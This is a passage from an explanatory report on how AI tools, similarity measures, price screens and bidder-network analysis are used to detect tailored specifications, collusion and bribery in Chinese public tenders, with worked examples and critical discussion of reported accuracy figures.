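The conditions that are hardest to catch don't appear to break any rule. In 2020 Feng Jiang, an official in Jiangshan, Zhejiang, set the purchasing parameters for a project to match a particular company's product. The company won, and he took more than 200,000 yuan. According to Phoenix, this came out only when investigators were already looking into him over a different project.

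The implementing regulations prohibit tender documents from naming a particular brand, patent or supplier, and from setting technical conditions that do not suit the project's actual needs. A checker can easily find a brand name but has far more trouble with a list of dimensions, weights and performance figures that each look sensible.

Suppose 12 manufacturers make a suitable street lamp and the tender document sets five technical requirements, each of which 60% of the manufacturers can meet. If the requirements are independent, the expected number of manufacturers that meet all five is 12 × 0.6⁵, or about 0.9. A checker that judges each requirement separately would find nothing wrong, even though the five together exclude all but about one company. An honest engineer with five reasonable preferences could produce the same list by accident.

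To detect conditions written for one bidder, the software would have to count the suppliers that can meet all the conditions at once. For construction companies, it would need current records of qualifications, completed contracts and available staff. Public bodies already hold much of this information. For products, it would need manufacturers' specifications, test certificates and prices, along with the parameters offered in past bids. Past bids alone would be misleading because they leave out companies that earlier tailored conditions kept from bidding.

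A low count would justify an alert, but some specialised markets have only one or two suppliers, so someone with technical knowledge would have to decide whether the project needs each requirement and whether a cheaper or more common product would do. The law allows a tenderer to buy without a tender when it needs a patented or proprietary technology that nothing can replace. A tenderer that instead holds an open competition only one company can win should be able to explain why.

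Under the NDRC's guide, tenderers are to settle their requirements through market research, consultation or similar means before inviting bids. The results could help a checker establish which alternatives the tenderer knew about. Tailoring can also start during this research, if the tenderer talks to only one manufacturer and copies its data sheet.

Lü Qian's *AI介入招投标预警腐败蛛丝马迹* (2026), a report in the business newspaper Yicai, says AI can screen for, among other things, parameters that fit one company too closely. It also warns that people will change their methods once models recognise a pattern. A checker that responds within minutes makes this easy, because a dishonest drafter who can run it repeatedly may reword a clause until the alert disappears. If the platform kept every draft, investigators could later see the changes.

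### Who has to act on an alert

The tenderer has the main responsibility for this check. The NDRC's guide requires the tenderer to review its tender document for conditions that exclude or restrict bidders, even if a tendering agent wrote it. AI output is only advisory, so the tenderer may disagree with an alert and keep the clause. It remains liable if the clause is unlawful, but the fine under the current tendering law is only 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. Even the maximum is less than 0.25% of the price ceiling for the Nan County road.

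The trading centre may run the checker but cannot veto the tender document, because the fair competition review rules bar governments from giving it approval powers. The department that supervises the sector can investigate and order a correction. In Shijiazhuang, the tool's results are meant to help that department with its review, so the tenderer is not the only one who sees the alerts.

Companies can also object to a condition, and the tenderer must then investigate. If the condition restricts competition, the tenderer must correct it and send written notice to every potential bidder that has obtained the document. A company that is still dissatisfied can complain to the supervising department. The NDRC's guide also encourages tenderers to publish the documents in advance for projects of wide public interest, which gives companies more time to object.

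Competitors may spot a tailored specification more easily than the software does, because they know whose product it describes. But they may keep quiet if they hope to win the same tenderer's next contract.

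## Finding collusion by comparing bid documents

Cover bids are cheap to produce because the people who write them reuse material. According to Liu Baoqi's first report, Liu Weipeng offered another company 2,000 yuan to bid for a 2021 contract to rebuild dangerous rural bridges in Yiyang, and 200 yuan for preparing the bid document. The 200 yuan was too little to pay for an original construction plan. Liu Weipeng's clerks kept the licences and staff certificates of the ring's eight companies on file and used them to produce bids to order. Bids prepared in one office like this tend to share text, pictures and mistakes.

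### Traces of a shared computer

Supervisors used digital traces to link bids long before software could compare the bids' meaning. When a company submits a bid online, the platform records its network (IP) address. The program that makes the bid file adds a machine code, which identifies the computer, and the file may also keep its author's name. Cost-estimating software often needs a licence key, called a lock, and the lock's number is recorded in the price file.

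These checks still catch bidders. In Pengze County, Jiangxi, a company from Inner Mongolia and one from Sichuan submitted bids with the same machine code for a river project. The county water bureau fined the two companies and their legal representatives a total of 105,000 yuan in May 2026, according to Jiujiang's planning commission. In August, Anhui's transport department described a similar case in which two bidders for a road upgrade in Huaiyuan County had prepared their prices with the same lock. The county fined each company about 38,000 yuan.

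Duan Chengwei, the police officer from central China, told Liu Baoqi that the newer rings avoid such traces by preparing their bids on several devices with different network addresses and machine codes. Honest companies can also come under suspicion, because two bidders who upload their files from the same hotel or print shop may share a network address.

### Matching passages

Disguising the content of a bid takes more work than disguising the computer it came from. But comparing content by hand is impractical, because each bid has to be compared with every other. Ji reports that a river project in Shangyu, Zhejiang, drew 288 bids. Checking every pair would take 288 × 287 / 2 = 41,328 comparisons.

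The simplest method is to cut each bid into short, overlapping sequences of words (or of characters, since Chinese has no spaces between words). For example, "Workers will cover the open trench every night" has eight words, which make four overlapping sequences of five words. The software collects the distinct sequences in each bid and calculates the Jaccard similarity. This is the number of sequences that appear in both bids, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

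J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two bids with identical sets of sequences score 1, and two bids with no sequence in common score 0.

Suppose that two bids for the county's road each contain 1,000 distinct sequences and share 250. Together they contain 1,000 + 1,000 − 250 = 1,750, so their similarity is 250/1,750, or 0.14. But both bidders copied 200 of the shared sequences from the tender document, because they had to repeat its requirements and confirm that they would meet them. The score drops sharply once the software removes those 200:

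| | Whole bids | Without text from the tender document |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct sequences in each bid | 1,000 | 800 |
| Sequences in both bids | 250 | 50 |
| Sequences in at least one bid | 1,750 | 1,550 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Without this step, two honest companies that carefully followed the instructions could look more alike than two colluders who shared a single chapter. Laws, technical standards and stock phrases can also make honest bids look alike. The software can reduce this effect by giving less weight to sequences that are common in past bids.

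Bid documents can contain copied text and still get a low score. The remaining 50 sequences might be stock phrases scattered over hundreds of pages, or they might come from one unbroken passage, which would be 54 words long if each sequence has five words. The score is 0.03 in both cases, but the unbroken passage is far more suspicious. A reviewer therefore needs to see the matching passages. According to Yang Wei, the Inner Mongolia power company's tool, for example, keeps the grounds for its alerts so that experts can check them.

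### Reworded text and reused pictures

Exact matching is easy to defeat. Changing "open" to "exposed" in the sentence about the trench alters all four sequences and lowers the similarity from 1 to 0, although the meaning is the same. The Chinese patent application *Multi-dimensional intelligent analysis integrated bid-picking evaluation risk prevention and control system* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists synonyms, restructured sentences and reordered paragraphs among the disguises that keyword comparison misses.

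Software can catch these by comparing meanings. It turns each passage into an embedding, as a tender-document checker does to find relevant regulations. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that can be pictured as an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction, whatever their length. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 0.96. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which typically contain hundreds of numbers or more.

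The two versions of the trench sentence would probably score close to 1, but two sentences by honest engineers might too, since both engineers know that a trench needs covering at night. All the bids for a road describe building the same road, so a high cosine score means little until the supervisor knows how similar unrelated bids for such work usually are. Passage length can also distort the score, as *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) argues.

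In a patent application, Feng and colleagues propose comparing bids one stretch at a time and flagging stretches where the similarity changes abnormally. Their system would then check whether the matching passages take up a similar share of each bid and begin at similar points. This check is sensible because two companies that happened to copy the same paragraph from a website would be less likely than colluding bidders to put it in the same place. However, the application is not evidence that the design catches bid-rigging rings.

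Software can compare pictures too. One method shrinks each picture to a small grid and records which squares are lighter than average. This gives a short fingerprint that usually stays the same when the picture is resized. Two honest bidders may both include a manufacturer's photograph of a pump or a drawing from the tender document, but the same photograph of a company's storage yard in both bids is much harder to explain. *Intelligent auxiliary bid evaluation method and system based on AI policy reasoning*, another Chinese patent application, combines features of the text, the pictures and the file itself into a set of fingerprints for detecting whether documents have a common origin.

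### Why shared mistakes matter more

In November 2026 the finance bureau in Wuhu, Anhui, ruled two companies' bids for a vocational college's agricultural research centre invalid. Phoenix reports that the companies' after-sales plans shared several long passages and the same errors. Both plans used the phrase "this construction project", which is odd in a purchase made under the rules for goods and services. The bureau did not explain in its notice how anyone found the match, so AI may not have been involved.

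Companies often have good reasons to use the same correct text, but nobody copies a mistake on purpose. Suppose bidders write their bids independently. If half of them use a certain standard phrase, it will appear in both bids in a quarter of all pairs. If only one in 1,000 makes a particular typing error, that error will appear in both bids in only one pair in a million.

Some errors are common because most people type Chinese by entering the pronunciation and choosing from a list of characters, and many pick the same wrong one. A shared error is strong evidence of collusion only if it is rare among other bidders.

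Two bids that share a rare error probably have a common origin, but the bidders did not necessarily collude. Another of the Wuhu errors was 转人, probably a slip for 转入 ("transfer to"). The characters 人 and 入 look almost identical but sound different, so someone typing by pronunciation would be unlikely to confuse them. The error may well have come from a scan of an older document. If so, one company could have copied from the other, or both could have copied the same faulty text from elsewhere.

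Bids can also share errors because they were written from the same template. If a popular template has ten mistakes, every company that uses it without proofreading will reproduce all ten. Ten shared errors are then no stronger evidence of collusion than one, because the template explains them all. An investigator can test this explanation by searching for the errors in bids from unrelated companies. If they appear in dozens of other bids, they probably came from a template, but if they appear in only two, contact between the bidders becomes more likely.

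A company may also unknowingly hire a bid-writing firm that works for a rival. This is legally risky even if innocent, because the tendering law's implementing regulations treat two bids as collusive if the same firm or person prepared them, or if they are abnormally similar.

### The sewer pipeline in Hefei

According to Xinhua, Hefei's model looks for unusual similarities in phrasing, paragraph structure, pictures and typing errors. In a tender for a sewer pipeline, it found 456 matching passages, 101 identical images and 44 shared typos in two bids that were supposed to be independent.

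Of the three figures, the number of shared typos is the strongest evidence. The 456 passages could include requirements from the tender document and extracts from technical standards, and some of the images could be standard drawings. But two people writing separately would be very unlikely to make the same 44 mistakes unless most of them were very common, so the bids almost certainly had a common source. To rule out a template, an investigator would still need to know whether other companies' bids contained the same errors. Xinhua doesn't report whether they did, or what happened to the two bidders.

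The city's totals are harder to interpret. Phoenix, citing *Anhui Daily*, reports that by June 2026 the model had monitored more than 200,000 bid documents and given "technical support" in 324 bid-rigging cases that the police solved. Xinhua attributes the 324 figure to local officials and says that alerts like the one in the sewer case helped solve them.

The 324 are therefore police cases in which the model helped in some way. An alert may have started some of the investigations, while in others the police may already have had a suspect and used the model to compare bids. Chinese police normally count a case as solved once they have evidence of the crime and have caught the main suspects, which happens before any trial, so 324 is not the number of convictions. It is also not the number of corrupt officials, because companies can rig a tender among themselves.

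Dividing 324 cases by 200,000 bids gives about one case for every 620 bids, but this is not a detection rate because a single case can involve many bids. Liu Weipeng's ring, for example, could count as one case, although one of its clerks alone handled more than 110 bids.

Neither Xinhua nor Phoenix reports how many alerts the model raised, how many were false, how many of the 324 cases ended in conviction, or how many the police would have solved without the model. The sewer case shows that the model can find copying that would take a person days to document. The number of cases suggests that police find the model useful, but it does not show how often an alert is right. Lü Qian also notes that close similarity between bids is not enough to establish collusion.

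### When AI writes the bids

All these methods assume that people working separately will write different text, but AI writing tools weaken this assumption. A July 2026 advertisement on China.com claims that 28,000 construction bosses have adopted one such tool, and Hualong, a Chongqing news site, reported the launch of another in September.

Several experiments have found that language models make people's writing more alike. *PersonaMail* (2026) describes one in which people wrote argumentative essays with or without help from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Those who had help used a narrower range of words and ideas, and their essays resembled one another more. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Doshi and Hauser's similar finding that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to one another. It also cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI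 made the writing more uniform but left the core content the same.

Bidders would not necessarily avoid the problem by choosing different tools, because styles converge even when people use models from different companies, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several specialised assistants might expose writers to a wider range of ideas than one general assistant. But a small construction company in a hurry will probably use one tool and accept most of what it produces.

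These studies covered essays, stories and other general writing, so they do not show how large the effect is in bids. It could be larger, because every bidder gives its tool the same tender document. The Bid Lab's *Using Generative AI in RFP Writing* (2025), a guide from an American bid consultancy, warns that companies using similar tools for one tender produce interchangeable answers, though it offers no data. The extra similarity could also be small, because so many bids were already alike. According to the advertisement on China.com, most companies assemble their bids from old templates, and evaluators read dozens of identical ones in a day.

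The advertised remedy may make matters worse, because the tool comes with a "skill pack" for each industry. The pack for municipal works covers drainage ditches and collecting wells for open trenches, the treatment of waterlogged foundations and the layered backfilling of pipes. Two honest companies bidding for a sewer could load the same pack and propose the same measures in the same order. The tool's maker also offers users 119 free sets of tendering templates and materials.

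A ring can use the same kind of AI tool to write each of its bids afresh. The bids would then share fewer exact passages, and probably fewer typing errors, since language models seldom make them. Investigators would lose some of their best evidence. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) warns that AI assistance can also mask the subtle markers of a writer's region and identity. Those markers could otherwise help an investigator recognise that the same person wrote several bids.

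Comparing meanings only partly solves this. It can still link two reworded versions of a text, but honest bids written with similar tools may now score just as high. If supervisors lower the threshold to catch disguised copies, they will flag more honest companies. If they raise it, they will miss more bidding rings.

AI can also create shared errors that wrongly suggest collusion. If a model generates a nonexistent technical standard, it may give the same false number to two companies that have never been in contact. The error would look rare and specific, and those qualities normally make a shared mistake convincing evidence of collusion.

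Shared details are better evidence of collusion if a general-purpose tool could not have supplied them. For example, two companies might give the same wrong length for an access road that the tender document does not mention, or include the same photograph of a machine that only one of them owns. A trading centre could also use popular writing tools to draft several bids for the same tender, then discount whatever the drafts have in common, as it does with text from the tender document. This would work less well for companies that gave the tools a lot of their own material.

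Similarities between older bids are easier to interpret. Phoenix reports that in September 2026 Anhui ordered a review, by both people and AI, of all construction projects since 2021. ChatGPT was released only at the end of 2022, so AI writing tools are unlikely to explain similarities between the earliest of those bids.

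## Finding collusion in prices and bidding records

Colluding bidders can have AI rewrite every page of their bids, but each bid still needs a price, and the trading platform records who bid and who won. Economists searched such records for collusion long before anyone used AI in tendering. They call a statistic that identifies suspicious tenders a screen.

### How far apart the prices are

The best-known price screen is the coefficient of variation. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) defines it as the standard deviation of all the bids in a tender divided by their mean. The standard deviation measures how far the bids typically lie from the mean. Dividing by the mean makes small and large contracts comparable.

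Suppose five companies bid 90, 94, 100, 106 and 110 for the county's road. The mean is 100, and the squared distances from it add up to 100 + 36 + 0 + 36 + 100 = 272. Dividing by four (one less than the number of bids) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 8.2. Dividing that by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of about 8%. If the bids are 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, the coefficient is about 1.6%.

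Honest bidders start from their own costs, which differ if, for example, one company has idle machines near the site and another would have to hire them. A cover bidder starts from the chosen winner's price and adds just enough to lose. In some Swiss cartels, members brought draft prices to a meeting and used the average to set both the winning and the losing bids. *On suspicious tracks* (2023) cites several studies in which the coefficient of variation, which measures the spread of bids relative to their average, fell while a cartel was active.

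Honest bids can also cluster, for example when companies buy the same materials at the same prices or use the same cost-estimating software. A published price ceiling also brings bids closer together. If honest bids were scattered at random between 90% and 100% of the ceiling, their coefficient of variation would be only about 3%. A threshold that works in a market without ceilings could therefore flag many honest Chinese tenders.

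In some rings, the cover bidders bid well above the chosen winner to make sure they lose, which leaves the lowest bid far from the rest. A second screen, the relative distance, measures this by dividing the gap between the two lowest bids by the standard deviation of the losing bids.

| Bids | Coefficient of variation | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 94, 100, 106, 110 | 8.2% | 0.6 |
| 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
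| 95, 100, 100.5, 101, 101.5 | 2.6% | 7.7 |

The relative distance flags the third tender but not the second. It can also flag an honest company that bids much less than its rivals, perhaps because it owns a quarry beside the road.

### A cartel that imitated competition

Other tests check whether prices follow costs. In a competitive market, companies that are close to the site and short of work should bid lower. Once a test accounts for these differences, an unusually high bid from one company should not predict an unusually high bid from another.

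A cartel of road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino often passed such tests without using side payments. Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026), in *Swimming in Dark Water*, reconstructed how the cartel worked between 1999 and 2005 from its written agreement and the records of 183 rigged tenders. The members met weekly and divided up the contracts, favouring companies that were nearby or had little work in hand, and so probably had the lowest costs. Members whose draft prices were too low had to raise them to protect the chosen winner. Because the bids followed costs, the standard tests often classed the cartel as competitive, although it had raised prices by an estimated 45% or more.

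Comparing bids with the tenderer's estimate would not have exposed the cartel. During the cartel, bids were close to the engineers' estimates or above them, but after it collapsed, the lowest bids were about 30 percentage points below them. The engineers had evidently come to treat cartel prices as normal. A Chinese price ceiling based on past contracts could have the same flaw.

The spread of the bids was more revealing. In *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025) studied a Swiss market, almost certainly Ticino, where all 17 companies belonged to the cartel. They found that statistics describing the spread clearly separated rigged tenders from competitive ones.

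### When the price nearest the average wins

The screens above mostly assume that the lowest price wins. In an average-bid auction, the contract goes to the company whose bid is closest to the average. Chang, Chen and Salmon (2015) explain in *An Investigation of the Average Bid Mechanism for Procurement Auctions* that buyers use this rule to avoid a winner who has underestimated the cost and abandons the job halfway through.

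The rule gives a ring a reason to submit many bids, because each one moves the average. Suppose four independent companies bid 90, 91, 92 and 93. Their average is 91.5, so the companies at 91 and 92 tie. Now a ring adds five cover bids at 99 and a bid of 95.7 from its chosen winner:

(90 + 91 + 92 + 93 + 5 × 99 + 95.7) / 10 = 95.67

The chosen winner's bid is 0.03 from the average, while the nearest independent bid, 93, is 2.67 away. The tenderer pays 4% to 5% more than it would have without the ring.

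The ring does not need to predict the independent bids exactly. With the same cover bids, its chosen company could have bid 98.9 and still narrowly won. The average would have been 95.99, which is 2.91 from the company's bid and 2.99 from the bid of 93. By aiming for the average, the ring gives up some profit for a margin of safety.

If the lowest price won, the company that bid 90 would get the contract and the five cover bids would achieve nothing. The ring would instead have to persuade its rivals not to compete, as Zhang Chao tried to do in Nan County.

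The scoring rule also changes what a rigged tender looks like. The four independent bids have a coefficient of variation of 1.4%. Adding the ring's six bids raises it to 4.0%, so a supervisor who looked only for tightly clustered prices would find the rigged tender less suspicious than the honest one.

One solution is to examine small groups of bidders separately. Imhof and Wallimann (2021), in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, calculated nine screens for groups of three companies across the tenders in which they met. They chose three because larger groups would miss the smallest rings. In the example, there is no variation in price among any three cover bidders. A real ring would vary its prices a little, but the group would probably still stand out. The method classified about 90% of groups correctly in data from Switzerland, Japan and Italy,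 including Italian auctions decided by an average price.

### Average-based scoring in China

The transport ministry's rules for highway tenders, in force since 2016, include a "reasonable low price" method, which scores bids that pass the basic checks solely by comparing their prices with a benchmark. Under the rules, construction tenders generally use either this method or one that ranks bids on technical merit and then picks the lowest-priced of the top-ranked bids. Average-based scoring is therefore a standard option for Chinese roads, although the rules do not show what share of tenders use it. A 2025 notice from Shanghai's housing commission also allows a "reasonable low price" method for all building and municipal works.

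No single method has replaced scoring bids against an average price. One road tender in Liaoning province used technical scores followed by the lowest price, so bidders had nothing to gain by shifting the average. Shanghai has another method, in which the lowest acceptable price wins and the company provides a guarantee to cover the risk of a very low bid. The city's rules for water projects limit this method to fixed-price contracts with finished construction drawings and to tenderers with a strict system for managing contracts. A nationwide order to switch methods is unlikely because the 2024 fair competition review rules forbid authorities to impose a particular evaluation method on tenderers.

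Other tenderers have kept the average but made it harder to predict. In July 2026 the tender document for a road in Chaoyang, Liaoning, set out three ways of averaging the bids, and the tenderer would draw one at random when it opened the prices. Some of these methods discard a few of the highest and lowest bids. One sorts the bids into narrow price bands and averages the bands, so five bids at the same price count no more than one. The tenderer then mixes in up to 19% of the price ceiling and takes off a random discount of up to 2% to get the benchmark. A bid loses two points for each percentage point above the benchmark and one for each percentage point below it.

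With the ten bids from the example and a price ceiling of 100, the three averaging methods all give results between about 95 and 96.3, so drawing one at random barely affects the ring's chances. The discount matters more, because the ring's bid of 95.7 beats the independent bid of 93 only if the final benchmark is above 94.8. That happens in roughly half of the possible draws, so the randomness reduces the ring's chance of winning from nearly certain to about even.

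But it also lets the ring use its spare companies differently. Instead of putting five bids at 99, the ring can spread them across the range where the benchmark is likely to fall, so that one of them wins whatever the draw. The group in Shaoxing staggered its prices in a similar way. In Chaoyang, the ring's bids would first have to pass the technical scoring, since the tenderer opens the prices of only the top 30% of bidders, with a minimum of three and a maximum of ten.

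Staggered prices can reveal a bidding ring if the steps between them are too regular. The Chaoyang document treats prices that differ in a regular pattern as collusion, and the bids of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 would fit that description. Whether a pattern is suspicious depends on how often it would arise by chance. *Intelligent recognition method and system for vendor violation based on Monte Carlo* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a patent application from a fuel company in the state-owned Huadian power group. It concerns suppliers whose prices differ by exactly one yuan. The proposed software would simulate many random bids and check whether real suppliers' prices are one yuan apart more often than the simulated ones.

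The comparison is necessary because small differences are common when prices fall within a narrow range. If two suppliers each choose a whole number of yuan at random between 500 and 520, their prices will be exactly one yuan apart about 9% of the time. A one-yuan difference in a single tender therefore means little, but the same difference between the same two suppliers in eight tenders out of ten would be hard to explain by chance.

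### Who bids with whom

A ring that disguises its prices still has to reuse its companies. Supervisors can map companies as a network, with each company as a node and a link between any two that have bid for the same contract. The software looks for groups that repeatedly bid for the same contracts. It can also add links for shared owners, staff or addresses, or for an evaluator who repeatedly appears when the same company wins. Five companies in Liu Weipeng's ring shared a contact person, which would have been such a link.

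Two large companies that bid for everything will enter many of the same tenders, so counting joint bids is not enough to find collusion. Guangzhou's trading group applied for a patent on one solution on 3 February 2026, a week before the guidelines were released. The application, *AI model and data analysis-based bidding abnormal behavior identification method and system* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), describes an index that rises with the number of tenders two companies enter together and falls as the product of their individual tender totals grows.

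Suppose two companies have both bid in the same 20 tenders. If each has bid 100 times in total, dividing their joint bids by the product of their total bids gives 20/10,000, or 0.002. If each has bid only in those 20 tenders, the result is 20/400, or 0.05, which is 25 times as high. But two newcomers that have each bid once, in the same tender, would score 1, so the software also needs a minimum number of joint bids.

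Yin and colleagues propose combining the index with a comparison of the underlying data in the companies' bid files. A neural network would then estimate the probability that each company is behaving abnormally. The application does not show that Guangzhou uses this design or that the design works.

Companies can have innocent reasons to keep bidding against each other. If only six companies in a province are qualified to build a certain kind of bridge, the same six will bid on every one. They may appear to take turns, because a company that has just won a large contract has no crews to spare and bids high for the next one. Checking which companies lose to which others narrows the search for collusion.

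In *Recurrent losers*, Villamil and Kertész (2026) looked for companies that repeatedly lost to the same rival in 200,065 public works contracts that district offices in the Philippines awarded between 2017 and 2025. For each pair of companies, they counted the tenders that both entered and how many each won, then compared these counts with what would be expected if every bidder in a tender had the same chance of winning. Suppose companies A and B both enter ten tenders, each with five bidders. By chance, B should win about two. The probability that B wins seven or more by chance is less than one in 1,000, so the test would probably report A as a recurrent loser to B.

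The method needs only the names of the bidders and the winner, so it works even without records of the losing prices. It found 8,728 such relationships in 407 of 564 markets, where a market is one office during one three-year congressional term. In simpler networks, each recurrent loser was usually tied to one winner. In denser networks, several winners drew on a larger pool of companies that rarely won.

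Investigators had referred three of the 188 district offices to the competition authority for bid-rigging. Two of them were among the 12 offices where the largest share of contested tenders in 2023–2025 involved a recurrent loser and its winner. This is encouraging, but three cases are too few to measure accuracy.

Villamil and Kertész stress that their results cannot prove collusion. Their calculation assumes that all bidders are equally capable, but a company with lower costs will also beat the same rivals repeatedly. They set their test so that about 5% of the reported relationships should be due to chance. The rest could still reflect differences in ability rather than corruption.

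### Models trained on known cartels

A machine-learning model can use many screens at once. Researchers train it on tenders from markets where authorities have uncovered a cartel. Each tender is labeled as rigged or competitive, and the model learns which combinations of figures distinguish the two. To be useful to a supervisor, it must also work in markets outside its training data.

Imhof, Viklund and Huber tested this in 2025 with data from 13 markets in seven countries, mostly for road building and other construction. They built a network in which each tender was a node and tenders with many bidders in common were linked. They measured this overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is also used to compare texts. If companies A, B, C and D bid for one contract and A, B, C and E for another, the tenders share three of five companies and score 0.6. The model combines each tender's price screens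 with those of linked tenders, and gives more weight to tenders that are close in time. A single unusual tender in a long series therefore distorts its results less.

The researchers trained the model on all the markets but one and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each market. Across eight markets in Switzerland and Okinawa, Japan, it classified 91% of tenders correctly on average. A conventional combination of models that used only the price screens classified 76% correctly. When the researchers added markets from Brazil, Finland and Sweden, the average fell to 84%, and accuracy in the three new countries was between 69% and 73%.

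Even the 91% is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried many settings for the model and reported the one that did best on the markets left out. Other settings gave averages as low as 79%, and a supervisor facing a new market would not know in advance which to choose. Some of the labels are also uncertain, because the Japanese authorities established collusion in only one of the four Okinawan markets and the researchers inferred it in the others.

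Overall accuracy also does not show the number of false alarms. The first two columns of figures in this table come from the version of the test with the three added countries. The last column is a calculation of how many alerts would be right if one tender in ten were rigged.

| Market left out of training | Rigged tenders caught | Competitive tenders wrongly flagged | Alerts that would be right |
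|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, market B | 93% | 0.6% | 94% |
| Okinawa, market A | 95% | 16% | 39% |
| Finland | 82% | 32% | 22% |
| Brazil | 50% | 22% | 20% |

In Finland the model caught most of the rigged tenders. But if 100 of every 1,000 tenders were rigged, it would correctly flag 82 of them and wrongly flag about 285 of the 900 honest ones. Nearly four in five alerts would be false. A supervisor might accept that when choosing which tenders to review, but not when deciding which companies to punish.

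These models work best when everyone in the tender belongs to the cartel, because honest outsiders make the prices look more natural. According to Imhof, Viklund and Huber, one earlier method was 84% accurate on tenders without outsiders, but similar methods were only 61% to 77% accurate when outsiders took part. Calculating the screens for subgroups of bidders raised accuracy by four or five percentage points.

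Their own model also did poorly on a cartel that supplied milk to schools in Ohio. Most of those tenders had only three bids, and members often protected one another's customers by not bidding, which left no price from them to analyse.

None of these models was trained on Chinese cartels, and average-based scoring could make bid prices in China follow quite different patterns. Police records could supply Chinese examples, including 324 solved cases in Hefei alone, but they would mainly cover rings that were careless enough to be caught.

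The main study of Chinese data, Chen Qianmiao's World Bank working paper *Rigging the Scores*, examined government procurement tenders that score bids on both price and quality. In these tenders, a procurement officer can tailor the scoring rules to one company and rely on cover bids to reach the number of bidders needed. Using statistical tests derived from an economic model of such behaviour, Chen found signs of manipulation in over 65% of the tenders. The estimate depends on how well the model describes honest bidding, and it concerns government procurement, which the guidelines mostly don't cover. It still suggests that searching for cartels among companies would miss much of the problem, because the person who arranges the cover bids may work for the buyer.

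### Guangzhou's 80 indicators

Guangzhou's platform combines several of these methods. Chen Zeyun reports that it has more than 80 risk indicators, including some for abnormal prices, arranged in four levels (core, warning, abnormal and extended). The platform used these indicators to analyze more than 138,000 projects across Guangdong.

With so many indicators, false alarms add up. If 80 independent indicators each wrongly flagged 1% of honest tenders, an honest tender would have a 55% chance (1 − 0.99⁸⁰) of setting off at least one. Among 138,000 honest projects, about 76,000 would have at least one alert. The real figure should be lower, since many indicators probably overlap. The four levels may also help if supervisors act only on the most serious signs or on several together.

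Chen Zeyun does not report the thresholds, the number of alerts or how many of them investigators confirmed. The count of 138,000 projects therefore measures how widely Guangzhou has applied its screens, but not how much collusion they have found. The trading group could test the platform on old tenders in which courts have since convicted the bidders, mixed with others that investigators had examined and cleared.

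## AI in scoring bids and supervising evaluation committees

A bidder that bribes an evaluator may not need to collude with other bidders, so its prices and bidding record can look normal. In May 2025 Anhui Construction Group and a partner bid for an underpass and road improvements in Hefei. According to a penalty notice that Phoenix published on 4 December 2026, a manager at Anhui Construction used three go-betweens to ask an expert on the evaluation committee for high marks. The partners won the contract at 157.7 million yuan. The manager then handed over 100,000 yuan for the expert, about 0.06% of the contract, and one of the go-betweens kept half. The expert returned his share, prosecutors did not charge him, and the city's supervision bureau fined him 30,000 yuan.

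AI could make bribing evaluators less useful by taking over some of the work in which they can do favours. It could also compare the evaluators' marks and issue a warning when one looks odd.

### What evaluators have to judge

An evaluation combines three tasks, and AI has a different role in each.

| Task | Example from the county's road | What AI does | What the experts do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking formal requirements | Is the business licence valid? | Finds the page and applies a rule | Confirm or overrule the result |
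| Scoring facts | How many similar roads has the company built? | Checks records and works out the marks | Confirm the marks and settle doubtful cases |
| Judging the technical plan | Would traffic keep moving during the work? | Analyses the plan and comments on it | Decide the mark |

An official at Zhejiang's water department told Ji that experts may spend seven hours of a ten-hour evaluation on routine checks of qualifications, past contracts and staff. That leaves three hours for comparing the technical plans, where their expertise matters most.

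Drawing experts at random makes them harder to bribe in advance, but a river specialist may end up judging a reservoir, or a cost expert a construction plan. The official said such experts tend to rely on general experience and feeling, and their marks can be badly wrong if bidders have also been courting them. Ji Min of Shanghai's trading group argued in a 2024 article that AI assistance significantly reduces the risks of discretion and makes scoring more uniform. This claim is most plausible for the first two tasks, which have right answers.

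### Checking 288 bids in Shangyu

Zhejiang's water department has a system called AI-ABES, which combines the Qwen model with engineers' rules. If a tender requires the project manager to hold a certain certificate, the software turns the scanned certificate into text, and the model looks for the passage that answers the requirement. A coded rule can then check that the name matches and the certificate has not expired.

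For the river project in Shangyu, the system divided the formal requirements into 26 items with 122 checkpoints. Ji reports that it checked all 288 bids in 29 minutes, taking less than ten seconds per bid, compared with about ten minutes for an expert. Ji also says it was 49 times as fast as the experts. At ten minutes a bid, the experts would have needed 48 hours, or 99 times as long, so the figure of 49 probably assumes about five minutes a bid. The system was much faster either way, but the 29 minutes don't include the time experts need to confirm its results. Even one minute of confirmation per bid would add almost five hours.

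The stated accuracy is 99.9%. The system checked 122 points on each of 288 bids, or 35,136 in total, so if the figure refers to individual checks, about 35 were wrong. One wrong result can be enough to exclude a company, so in the worst case the errors would affect 35 bidders, or 12% of the field. If the figure refers to whole bids, the system probably made no mistakes. Ji does not say which it refers to, or who determined the correct answers.

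AI-ABES checks facts in the bid, such as past contracts, against the provincial trading platform and the water department's own records. This catches forged contracts, a common kind of fraud, because government records are harder to forge than documents in a bid. Contracts in other provinces are harder to check, so the department writes to the authorities there.

Guangzhou's system goes further by scoring objective items itself, and experts then review the marks. Chen Zeyun reports accuracy of over 93% and an efficiency gain of nearly 60% on the construction contracts where the trading group uses it. The 93% is also undefined. If it is the share of individual marks that are right, and a bid has ten such marks with independent errors, all ten would be right only 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰), so the experts' review would be essential. The percentages for Guangzhou and Zhejiang may measure different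 tasks, so they can't be used to conclude that Guangzhou's system is worse.

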